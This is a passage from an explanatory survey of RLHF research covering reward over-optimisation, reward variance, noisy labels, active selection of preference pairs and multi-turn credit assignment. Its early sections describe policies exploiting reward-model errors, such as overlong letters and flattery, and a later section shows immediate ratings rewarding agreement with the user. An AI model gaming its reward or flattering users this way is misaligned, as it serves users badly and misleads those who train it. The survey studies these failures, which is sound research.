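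Gao and colleagues discuss two main causes. The first is random error in the scores. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal spread, then on average only half of any gain in the measured reward is real. Such noise slows progress but can't make the true reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, which is that the policy starts to produce answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, as with the 2,000-word letter.

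The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people because it labels every pair consistently and is the same type of model as the ones trained to imitate it. The experiment also can't capture errors in the judgements themselves. If contractors prefer flattery, for example, a policy could match the gold model perfectly and still serve users badly.

### Three remedies

The KL penalty is the most common protection, but in Gao and colleagues' tests it worked much like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty. They warn that other training settings might give a different result. On this evidence, the penalty helps a developer avoid training past the point where the true reward is highest, but it doesn't raise that maximum.

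The developer also needs to know how much drift to allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule based on the number of comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer wastes information that the comparisons contain. If K is larger, the extra drift can't bring any further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only 0.69, so it justifies only a little more drift.

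The researchers tested the rule with a design like Gao and colleagues', using requests collected by LMArena and treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed the predicted curve. For their smallest reward model, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results strongly support steeply diminishing returns but don't show that the square root is exactly right. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The researchers tested only best-of-n and a method that reweights existing replies. They didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning or use new human judgements, so the rule is best treated as a guide.

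An alternative is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest. The models in this ensemble may make different mistakes, so a letter that exploits an error in one may get a poor score from another. But if all the judges favoured longer letters, every model will probably share that bias. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one, from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues state that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

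The remaining remedy is to collect fresh choices. After some training, people judge replies from the improved policy, and the developer fits a new reward model to data that now includes the 2,000-word letters. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add v × d × log k to the true reward. Going from one round to four would add about 1.4 × v × d, and going from four to sixteen would add the same amount again. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances from each round can be added together.

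### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that this can be misleading, because accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores.

Suppose one reward model gives four drafts of the letter scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2.99, 3, 3 and 3.01. Both rank the drafts in the same order, so they are equally accurate. But the best draft has an advantage of 1 under the first set of scores and only 0.01 under the second, so the policy gets a signal a hundred times weaker. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example, but not every case. A reward model may use most of its scale to separate sensible letters from gibberish that the policy never writes. Standardizing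 its scores would still leave the four sensible drafts close together.

Razin and colleagues measure this by reward variance, which is how widely scores spread across the replies the policy is likely to give. They prove that low variance slows training, however accurate the reward model is. If the variance falls to a thousandth, their lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement becomes ten times as long.

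They then tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, again using a separate reward model as the ground truth. Some of the reward models had learned from pairs of the language model's own replies, and others from existing replies in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made one artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but with only small gaps between the scores.

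| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the early stages, some imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training data, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the exact values matter less than the pattern.

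Accuracy still matters, because when training against an imperfect reward model went on long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also tried four publicly available reward models. The one with the lowest score on a standard accuracy test had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in measured reward, but not in true reward. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so no single public ranking can identify the best one for every policy. For best-of-n, by contrast, perfect accuracy is always enough, because picking the top reply depends only on the order in which the reward model ranks the replies.

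### Fresh replies or a fixed set?

The table is also relevant to the choice between online and offline training. In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of replies, as DPO normally does. In online training, the policy keeps generating new replies and learns from their scores. PPO is online in this sense, but its reward model may still depend on old human choices. InstructGPT's reward model did, since most of its comparisons involved replies from models trained only by imitation.

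Of the three trained reward models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback did best on UltraFeedback replies and worst on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. This is good evidence for asking people to judge what the current policy writes. But every policy in the experiment learned from fresh replies, so the results don't show that online training beats offline training.

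Other results show that offline methods can be competitive. DPO did better than PPO at summarising while using only recorded pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried an offline version of PPO that had no reward model and instead gave every chosen reply a reward of +1 and every rejected reply −1. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings. Over-optimisation is still a risk without a reward model. Aouad and colleagues report that a 2024 study found the same rise and fall in true performance for direct methods such as DPO.

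A developer who trains the letter-writing assistant offline therefore doesn't have to generate replies during training, but the recorded letters will resemble the assistant's current ones less and less. Before each new round, she could have people compare a few hundred pairs of its latest letters and check whether the reward model's scores or the policy's own log-ratios still predict their choices.

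## How many human judgements are needed when they are few or noisy?

A single human choice between two replies carries little information, partly because another person would often have chosen differently. A developer can collect more choices, correct for mistakes in the existing ones, or pick more carefully which pairs to show people. The largest reported reduction in the number of choices needed is tenfold, but that experiment used a model's choices instead of people's.

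### What one choice is worth

Two raters who agree on 73% of pairs of letters, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did, each pick the better letter about 84% of the time if their errors are independent. The probability of an error, ε, follows from the chance that both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.73

The solution is ε = (1 − √0.46) / 2, or about 0.16.

Information theory measures information in bits. A perfectly reliable answer to a yes-or-no question supplies one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An answer that is wrong 16% of the time supplies

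1 + ε × log₂ ε + (1 − ε) × log₂(1 − ε) = 1 − 0.424 − 0.212 = 0.364 bits.

Errors also make differences between systems harder to detect. If one version of the assistant writes the better letter 60% of the time, these raters will pick it only 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 56.8% of the time. Its lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 6.8, which is 1 − 2ε, or 0.68, of its original size. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so it grows by a factor of 1 / 0.68², or about 2.2, from 196 with perfect raters to about 425.

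The same steps give very different results for the three agreement rates that earlier studies reported:

| Agreement | Each rater is wrong | Bits per choice | Labels needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers) | 25% | 0.20 | 3.8 times |
| 73% (InstructGPT's contractors) | 16% | 0.36 | 2.2 times |
| 81% (MT-bench, without ties) | 11% | 0.51 | 1.6 times |

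Asking three people about the same pair and taking the majority answer cuts the 16% error rate to 7%. But the three votes together provide only about 0.71 bits of information, because the later votes partly repeat the first, whereas votes on three unrelated pairs provide 1.09 bits. A developer fitting a reward model will therefore usually learn more from new pairs. Repeated votes make more sense when she needs the right answer for one particular pair, such as a test question for new annotators.

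### Shared mistakes and hard pairs

The calculation fails if raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both raters are right on 56.5% of the pairs, both are wrong on 16.5% because they are impressed by length, and they disagree on the other 27%. They still agree 73% of the time, but each is now wrong 30% of the time. Extra votes from raters who share this bias would only make the developer more confident in the wrong letters.

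Errors also cluster on hard pairs. If 46% of pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would again be 73%. A label would supply one bit on an obvious pair and nothing on a coin toss, for an average of 0.46 bits per label. Asking only about obvious pairs isn't necessarily best, because the reward model may already rank them correctly, and then the labels add nothing new.

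### Collecting more choices

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. About 40% of their data was general chat, and the rest was mathematics and code. Reward models trained on more data were better at picking the best of several replies, and adding new requests helped more than adding replies to existing ones.

The reinforcement learning stage was more disappointing. The policy improved quickly at first, but further training data brought only marginal gains, even though the measured reward kept rising. Hou and colleagues suggest that the training method or errors in the reward model may be responsible. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell noticeably when training used 20% or 50% of the newly collected requests instead of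 10%, and attributes the drop to a shortage of good requests.

### Training on labels that may be wrong

Researchers can measure the damage from bad labels by reversing some on purpose. In one set of tests in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), a model trained by DPO beat its starting model 85.4% of the time with the original labels, 80.4% with a fifth of the labels reversed, and 69.8% with two-fifths reversed. Dr. DPO, a variant that gives less weight to pairs whose labels look implausible, scored 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6% under the same three conditions.

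A large dataset contains many labels, and random reversals partly cancel out. This helps explain how DPO still won 69.8% of the time, even though a label with a 40% chance of reversal carries at most 0.03 of a bit. The starting model is also easy to beat. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on partly reversed labels with the same model trained on clean ones. As the share of reversed labels rose, ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 50% to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%.

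*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a simple correction called robust DPO. It assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed and replaces the usual loss for a pair with

((1 − ε) × L(label as recorded) − ε × L(label reversed)) / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. In the earlier DPO example, the policy gave the recorded choice a probability of 0.574, so L is 0.55 for the recorded label and 0.85 for the reverse. With ε at 0.16, the corrected losses are 0.48 and 0.92. If the recorded choice is the true one, 84% of labels for such pairs will give 0.48 and 16% will give 0.92. Their average is 0.55, the loss that clean labels would have given.

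The correction removes the bias but can't restore the missing information. The two possible losses are now 0.44 apart instead of 0.30, so a single wrong label disturbs training more. The variance caused by reversals grows by a factor of (0.44 / 0.30)², or about 2.2, the same factor as before.

The developer also has to choose ε. The *Guide* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real data, but she shouldn't simply use the 0.16 derived from her raters' agreement. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for disagreement over close pairs, so she could be correcting for it twice.

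A single ε is also unrealistic if people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate probability of reversal for each pair from features such as the length of the replies. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates these probabilities during training. After its researchers reversed 20% of the labels, the average estimate was 47% for the reversed labels and 20% for the others. This difference is useful, but there were four times as many untouched labels, so they still accounted for about 62% of the estimated reversals. Some of the untouched labels may have been wrong from the start.

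In *RLTHF* (2025), a model reversed 25% of the human choices in one public dataset and 20% in another, and DPO worked better with the altered labels. Many of the original choices were probably careless mistakes, but a model that reverses so many may also remove the preferences of a minority. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead proposes estimating how attentively each user chooses and filtering the data accordingly. This could preserve an unusual preference if the user expresses it consistently.

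### Asking where the reward models disagree

In active learning, a program chooses which examples people should label, usually those whose labels would most improve the reward model. An even prediction alone isn't enough to identify them. Suppose a developer fits 100 slightly different reward models to the same choices. For one pair of letters, all 100 predict that people will split evenly. For another pair, 50 give the first letter a 90% chance of being preferred and 50 give it a 10% chance. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only labels for the second would show which reward models are wrong. A program can find such pairs by calculating the variance of the predictions, which is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second.

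Training 100 full reward models would take a lot of computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) instead estimates the uncertainty from roughly 512 parameters in the last layer of one reward model. It measures how sharply the loss rises as those parameters move away from their best values. If the loss rises slowly, quite different values would fit the choices almost as well, so the predictions are uncertain.

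With 1,400 choices, the best setting predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 56.1% when pairs were selected at random. With 3,500 choices, the gap was wider, at 63.5% compared with 54.9%. However, the larger test was run only once, and random selection did worse than it had with less data, so luck may explain some of the gap. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model supplied the choices.

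A program can also pick the right replies for people to judge but pair them badly. Suppose the assistant has a standard style of letter and two untried styles. Comparing the untried styles with each other doesn't show whether either is better than the standard one. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that an existing method can keep making this mistake for an extremely long time. They propose comparing a reply from the current policy with one from the previous version of the policy. Their guarantee covers a simplified problem with a fixed list of possible replies.

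### Under 20,000 labels instead of 200,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combined this kind of selection with frequent training. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that had been trained by imitation but not with RLHF. The study used 200,000 requests for training and 1,000 each for tuning and the final evaluation. The requests covered subjects such as writing, coding, summarising and science, and each training request produced one choice between two replies.

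They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Whose replies are compared | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model's | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy's | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
| Online RLHF | The latest policy's, in random pairs | A little after every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | The latest policy's, in pairs chosen for uncertainty | A little after every 64 choices |

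All four train the policy on pairs of replies. If the reward model gives one reply a 70% chance of being chosen over the other, the training signal is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 for that reply and −0.2 for the other. With this rule, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. For example, a nudge of 0.01 would change the signals to +0.21 and −0.19.

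A plausible reason this helps is that making a reply less likely can shift its probability to any other text, including nonsense, whereas making a reply more likely reinforces something the policy has just written. Training more slowly or reverting to a version from before the collapse also avoided the problem but gave worse results.

To choose which two replies a person will compare, information-directed exploration generates 16 replies to a request, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached, each making its own prediction, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. These networks increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. For a request to classify a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

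With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Offline RLHF was the weakest of the four algorithms, and online RLHF with random pairs also did much better, so not all of the reduction comes from choosing better questions. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, as some versions of DPO do, but couldn't make it competitive.

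As background for their result, they cite Hou and colleagues as finding insignificant gains from much more preference data. This is too broad, because the marginal gains came from extra data for training the policy, while extra data for the reward model did help.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would need only 1 million choices to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. To get this thousandfold gain, they fitted the following curve to each algorithm's win rate:

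win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b describes how quickly the remaining losses disappear. If the two algorithms have exponents b₁ and b₂, the gain is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at 1 million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If it were only 1.5 times b₂, the gain at 1 million would be about 70. A modest error in the shape of either curve therefore greatly changes the projection. The offline curve also extends to 5,000 times as many choices as anyone tested.

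Even the tenfold gain hasn't yet been shown with real raters. Every choice came from a simulator, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator turned its scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning algorithm also assumes. Real raters may fit that formula less well, because they get tired, differ in taste and sometimes favour whichever reply they see first.

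The same simulator determined the final win rates. If it overrates confident or long replies, a policy that learns to exploit this will appear to improve in both training and testing. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is much larger than the policy, its choices are complex enough that the results are likely to carry over to people. This is a reasonable argument that the task was difficult, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting replies. The experiment also covered only single replies, and the researchers leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

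### Close calls or clear contrasts?

Researchers disagree about which pairs are most useful. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for pairs whose order is still unsettled. Suppose that the estimated gap between two letters is 3, give or take 2. The gap is uncertain, but it is almost certainly positive, so the order is settled. If the estimate for another pair is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either letter could be better. Their simpler method asks about the pair with the highest value of

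margin of error − size of the estimated gap

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. They prove that this can save many labels. In a simplified case with 100 unrelated comparisons, one of which has a gap of 0.1 while the others have a gap of 1, a method that always targets the widest margin needs labels in proportion to 100 / 0.1², or 10,000. Theirs needs labels in proportion to 100 + 1 / 0.1², or 200, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

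The goal in this theory is to rank every pair correctly, which isn't quite what the developer wants, because the user loses little when the assistant writes the slightly worse of two nearly equal letters. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that how a better reward model affects the final policy is still an open question.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that pairs of replies with clear contrasts were better for training with DPO. They collected replies from 30 models of very different quality, used a language model as the judge, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the selected pairs. The table shows the gains in that model's average score on four tests and in the score of a reward model trained on the same pairs. All scores run from 0 to 1.

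| How the pair was chosen | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two replies likely to be among the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One reply likely to be good, one likely to be bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large Qwen model's reply over a small one's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

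Training with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by the two gap-based methods gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset, a much smaller reduction. The selected pairs also worked well with two alternatives to DPO.

The last row shows that assuming the large model's reply was better, without any judging, worked best with DPO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the policy on a strong reply paired with a weak one, rather than from the judge. But the same shortcut produced by far the worst reward model and did poorly with the alternatives to DPO, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

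Uncertain comparisons did worse than random ones here, yet Asghari and colleagues succeeded with them. This is probably because DPO uses the same pairs to learn what people like and to change the policy, while Asghari and colleagues partly separate the two. They ask about the uncertain pair, fit the reward model to the answer, and then also train the policy on pairs that combine the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 replies. If so, uncertain pairs are useful for improving the reward model, and pairs with a clear difference in score are useful for improving the policy.

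### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection in online DPO. The study trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. The active method picked requests on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large gap between the policy's own implied scores. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

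Active selection did help one model, Gemma-2B. Under one judge, its average accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.55 percentage points with random pairs, because training collapsed in some runs, but barely changed with active selection. The differences were much smaller for two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already have most of the abilities they need, so almost any sensible set of comparisons will steer them. The candidate replies may also matter, because Oh and colleagues drew their pairs from a single policy, whose replies tend to be similar, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could choose among 30 models. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and *ActiveDPO* (2025) also found an earlier version of that method unreliable. It worked well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama 2. *ActiveDPO* proposes a different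 selection rule and argues that extra computing is usually much cheaper than human labels, but the computing saves money only if it reduces the number of labels needed.

### Stored choices and live people

None of these selection experiments had live annotators judge the chosen pairs. Some use stored human choices, which is closer to the real task but limits the program to pairs that somebody has already judged. In *ActiveDPO*, for example, the stored labels don't cover the new replies its policy writes, so a reward model has to supply the choices. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested its method on stored Chatbot Arena votes and the choices of 17 model judges. It warns that a pair that looks informative about people's preferences may mainly reveal a judge's bias.

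Live annotators would also have to keep up with training. If the policy changes after every 64 choices, somebody must judge those 64 pairs before training can continue. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proposes collecting larger batches and choosing a varied set of comparisons from each, so that many people can work at the same time. However, the earlier answers in a batch can't be used to choose the later questions.

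Active selection may also choose pairs that are harder to judge. If that lowered agreement among raters from 73% to 63%, the developer would need about 1.8 times as many labels for the same precision, and a tenfold saving in labels would shrink to less than sixfold.

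## Which turn of a conversation earned the rating?

A rating at the end of a conversation applies to all of it, so it doesn't identify the reply that pleased or annoyed the user. Several recent methods estimate how much each reply contributed, and in their developers' tests they work better than giving every reply the same credit. But nearly all of those tests used language models in place of users, and people have confirmed few of the gains.

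### One mistake in six replies

Suppose the assistant has four conversations that begin with the same request for help with the letter to the estranged friend. Users rate them 5, 4, 4 and 1. In the last conversation, the first four replies are good. The fifth gets the loan backwards and apologises for a debt the friend owes. The sixth corrects the mistake, but the user is already annoyed and gives the conversation 1 out of 5.

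A common way to train on such ratings is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert traces to a 2024 project on mathematics by the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO normally uses a second network to estimate a baseline. GRPO does without it and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same request. In the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives, the advantage of attempt j is

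A(j) = (R(j) − mean) / spread

where R(j) is the attempt's reward and the spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The mean of the four ratings is 3.5. The differences from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5, their squares average 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5. The four conversations therefore have advantages of +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on the last conversation makes all six replies less likely, including the four good ones and the correction. Any clumsy reply in the first conversation would also get an advantage of +1.

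More data reduces these errors, because good replies turn up more often in good conversations, but it takes a lot of data. If six replies contribute equally and independently to a rating, each accounts for only a sixth of the variation in ratings, and the rest is noise when judging that reply. A Go program can average out such noise by playing many games against itself, which an assistant rated by people can't do.

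Lambert also notes that dividing by the spread produces large advantages in groups with little variation. Ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3 have a spread of only 0.43, so the conversation rated 3 gets −1.73, a slightly larger penalty than the conversation rated 1 got. If all four conversations get a 4, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

The most direct way to find the bad reply would be to keep the first four replies fixed and try several versions of the fifth. But *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that conversations usually diverge from the first reply onward, so two rarely reach the same point. Creating the branches deliberately, with four options at each of six turns, would take 4⁶, or 4,096, conversations. A second network, like the one PPO uses, could estimate the value of each point, but its errors can build up over a long conversation.

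### Why not rate each reply by itself?

The developer could ask for a rating after every reply and train on those ratings alone. This would catch the fifth reply, but it would also favour replies that please the user now and do harm later.

Suppose the user complains that her friend is selfish. If the assistant agrees, she is pleased and the reply earns +2. The next turn earns nothing, and the one after that earns −4 because she sees how harsh the letter has become and has to start again. If the assistant instead asks what the friend said, she is slightly irritated and the reply earns −1, but her answer leads to a much better draft, and the next two turns earn +3 and +2. Immediate ratings therefore favour agreeing with her, even though asking earns more over the three turns.

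The usual correction is to credit a reply with its return, which includes the rewards of later turns:

return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reply's own reward, r₂ is the next turn's, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later turns less weight. With γ at 0.95, agreeing has a return of about −1.6 and asking about 3.7.

A return still depends on luck in the later turns, and rewards on different time scales can be hard to combine. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent by scoring each turn with rules on repetition, length, tone and the like, and adding a final reward for making the sale and following regulations. If a sale is worth 10 points and a good tone 0.1, differences in tone almost disappear when the two are added and standardised together. Small rewards can also outweigh the final one if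 they are frequent enough, in which case the agent learns to be polite but stops trying to sell.

Their solution is to standardise the two kinds of advantage separately before adding them. The full method made a sale in 24.4% of simulated conversations. Training on single turns brought this down to 21.6%, below the 22.2% of the model they started from. Removing only the separate standardisation brought it down to 24.1%, so learning from whole conversations mattered much more than the way of combining the rewards. (A sale is also the company's idea of success, and some customers may be better off without one.)

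### Rewarding progress

MICA was designed for emotional support. One language model plays a distressed user, and another judges after each reply how far the user still needs understanding, comfort and active help. These three numbers, x, y and z, are treated as a position, and the distance still to go is

√(x² + y² + z²)

A reply's reward is how much it shortens this distance. If the needs go from (6, 8, 0) to (6, 0, 0), the distance falls from 10 to 6 and the reply gets a reward of 4. If the next reply raises the distance to 7, its reward is −1, even though the user is still better off than at the start. Rewarding the distance itself would have given that second reply credit for the improvement the first one made. The assistant also can't gain much by upsetting the user and then calming her down, because the two rewards nearly cancel in the return.

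MICA gives each reply two advantages and averages them. The first compares the reply's return with the returns at the same turn in other conversations from the same starting scenario. The second compares the reply's immediate reward with those of all replies in the group. The ordinary GRPO baseline used the same turn rewards but summed them into one score per conversation, so any difference should come mainly from how credit was divided. The table shows scores on EMPA, the emotional support benchmark the researchers used to build their training environment.

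| Model | Before training | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

MICA did better with every model, but the improvement was much smaller outside EMPA. Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.5 points on EMPA and only 1.3 on EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence. The tests measure different things, but the gap suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to EMPA. Switching among three judges during training changed the final EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points, so the gain doesn't depend on one judge's preferences, though the three may share some.

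Zhu and colleagues use the simulated user in EIBench for training as well as testing. The simulated user's running scores for emotion and relationship double as turn rewards, at no extra cost. A reply's reward is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship, divided by 100. Its advantage is then

the conversation's GRPO advantage + 15 × (the reply's reward − the average reward in that conversation)

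In the conversation rated 1, suppose that every good reply earns 0.02 and the one with the mistake earns −0.16, for an average of −0.01. The mistake's advantage becomes −1.67 + 15 × (−0.15) = −3.92, and each of the other replies gets −1.67 + 15 × 0.03 = −1.22. Training now discourages the mistake much more than the good replies, but it still discourages the good replies, because the second term only redistributes credit within the conversation and leaves the average advantage at −1.67.

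Zhu and colleagues chose this deliberately. Without subtracting the average, a conversation full of pleasing replies would get a bonus beyond what its final result deserved. They also set a minimum for the spread, so that near ties can't produce huge advantages. EIBench's final scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | EIBench score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Final result only | −4.9 |
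| Turn rewards added without subtracting the average | 10.0 |
| Full method without a minimum spread | 14.4 |
| Full method | 22.4 |

### The user's next message

A user's next message is often a response to what the assistant has just done. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses these responses in FACA, a method for training customer-service agents that look up records and change bookings. At the end of each conversation, a program checks the database or other final state and gives 1 for success or 0 for failure. During the conversation, the model playing the customer also attaches a private label to each of its own messages. Confirming something, finishing, or giving information the agent asked for counts as +1. Asking for clarification, objecting or changing the goal counts as −1, and a vague answer counts as 0.

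The training program standardises each label against the labels at the same turn in other conversations, then adds half the result to the advantage from the final outcome. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every conversation succeeds or every one fails, but the labels are still useful there. Such groups made up 39% of the total for the smaller model and 31% for the larger.

Across nine sets of tasks, the average success rate was 40.6% for the smaller model and 52.7% for the larger one, up from 34.7% and 42.5% with training on the outcome alone. Most of the gain came from telecoms, where customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened. On one set of telecoms tasks, the larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%, although neither model had practised on telecoms during reinforcement learning. The larger model got worse on two of the three retail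 sets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reactions help when the customer can see the effect of the agent's last step, which they often can't when the work happens inside a database.

They also tested whether the content and timing of the labels mattered. In single runs with the smaller model, correctly matched labels averaged 39.4%, against 34.7% with no labels. Moving each label by one turn gave 33.9%, and randomising the labels gave 32.7%. This is good evidence that the gain came from the reactions and not from the extra variation that labels add to training.

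The labels would need to change for open-ended conversation. If a question from the assistant led the woman to apologise instead of asking for her money back, FACA would record a change of goal and score that question −1. Zhao and colleagues accept that a customer may change her mind for reasons unrelated to the agent, but in a conversation about a friendship, a change of mind may be the best thing the assistant achieves.

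### Comparing replies from the same point

DialogGRPO, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), simplifies what counts as the same point in a conversation so that replies at that point can be compared. It trains assistants to ask for missing information before they answer. The researchers took detailed requests people had made to a commercial assistant and removed some of the details. In one example, a request for a Japanese restaurant suited to a business dinner, at about $120 a head and with a private room, becomes "Palo Alto Japanese food".

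In DialogGRPO, a point in the conversation is simply the set of facts that the assistant knows. If one conversation uncovers the budget and then the occasion, and another uncovers them in the opposite order, both arrive at the same point. Before training, a strong language model builds a graph of these points and the questions that lead from one to another, while a simulated user supplies the answers. Each question then gets a reward with two parts:

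facts gained now + average result of the paths that follow

The first part has a weight and an upper limit. A path's result is how well the final answer covers the user's needs, minus a small penalty for each question. GRPO's formula then compares the questions available at the same point. Since the graph already exists, training doesn't need a simulated user to answer new questions.

Before training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in response to 1.6% of requests whose purpose was unclear. After training, it did so for 88.4% of them. For requests that were already complete, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 5.2%. A score for how well its answers covered the user's needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Imitating the best paths in the graph was enough to reach 0.60, so dividing the credit between questions accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement.

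The researchers also trained a version without the second part of the reward. It learned almost as many facts per question as the full method, but its answers scored 0.58, worse than imitation. Judging each turn alone can reward questions like these, which were productive in the short term but left the model with less of what it needed for the answer.

Reducing a conversation to a set of facts works better for restaurant recommendations than for conversations about grief or quarrels. The graph could record that the friend borrowed £500, but not that the user felt accused when the assistant asked about it. The method also assumes that the user's needs stay fixed.

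*CollabLLM* (2025) estimates a reply's later effect by simulating how the conversation might continue. Suppose three simulated continuations after a clarifying question end with scores of 4, 5 and 3, while three after an immediate draft end with 3, 2 and 4. The question is rated higher because its average is 4, compared with 3 for the draft. This method can capture the effect of anything the simulated user responds to, including tone, but it needs new simulations for every reply. CollabLLM raised performance on its tasks, which included writing documents, by an average of 18.5%.

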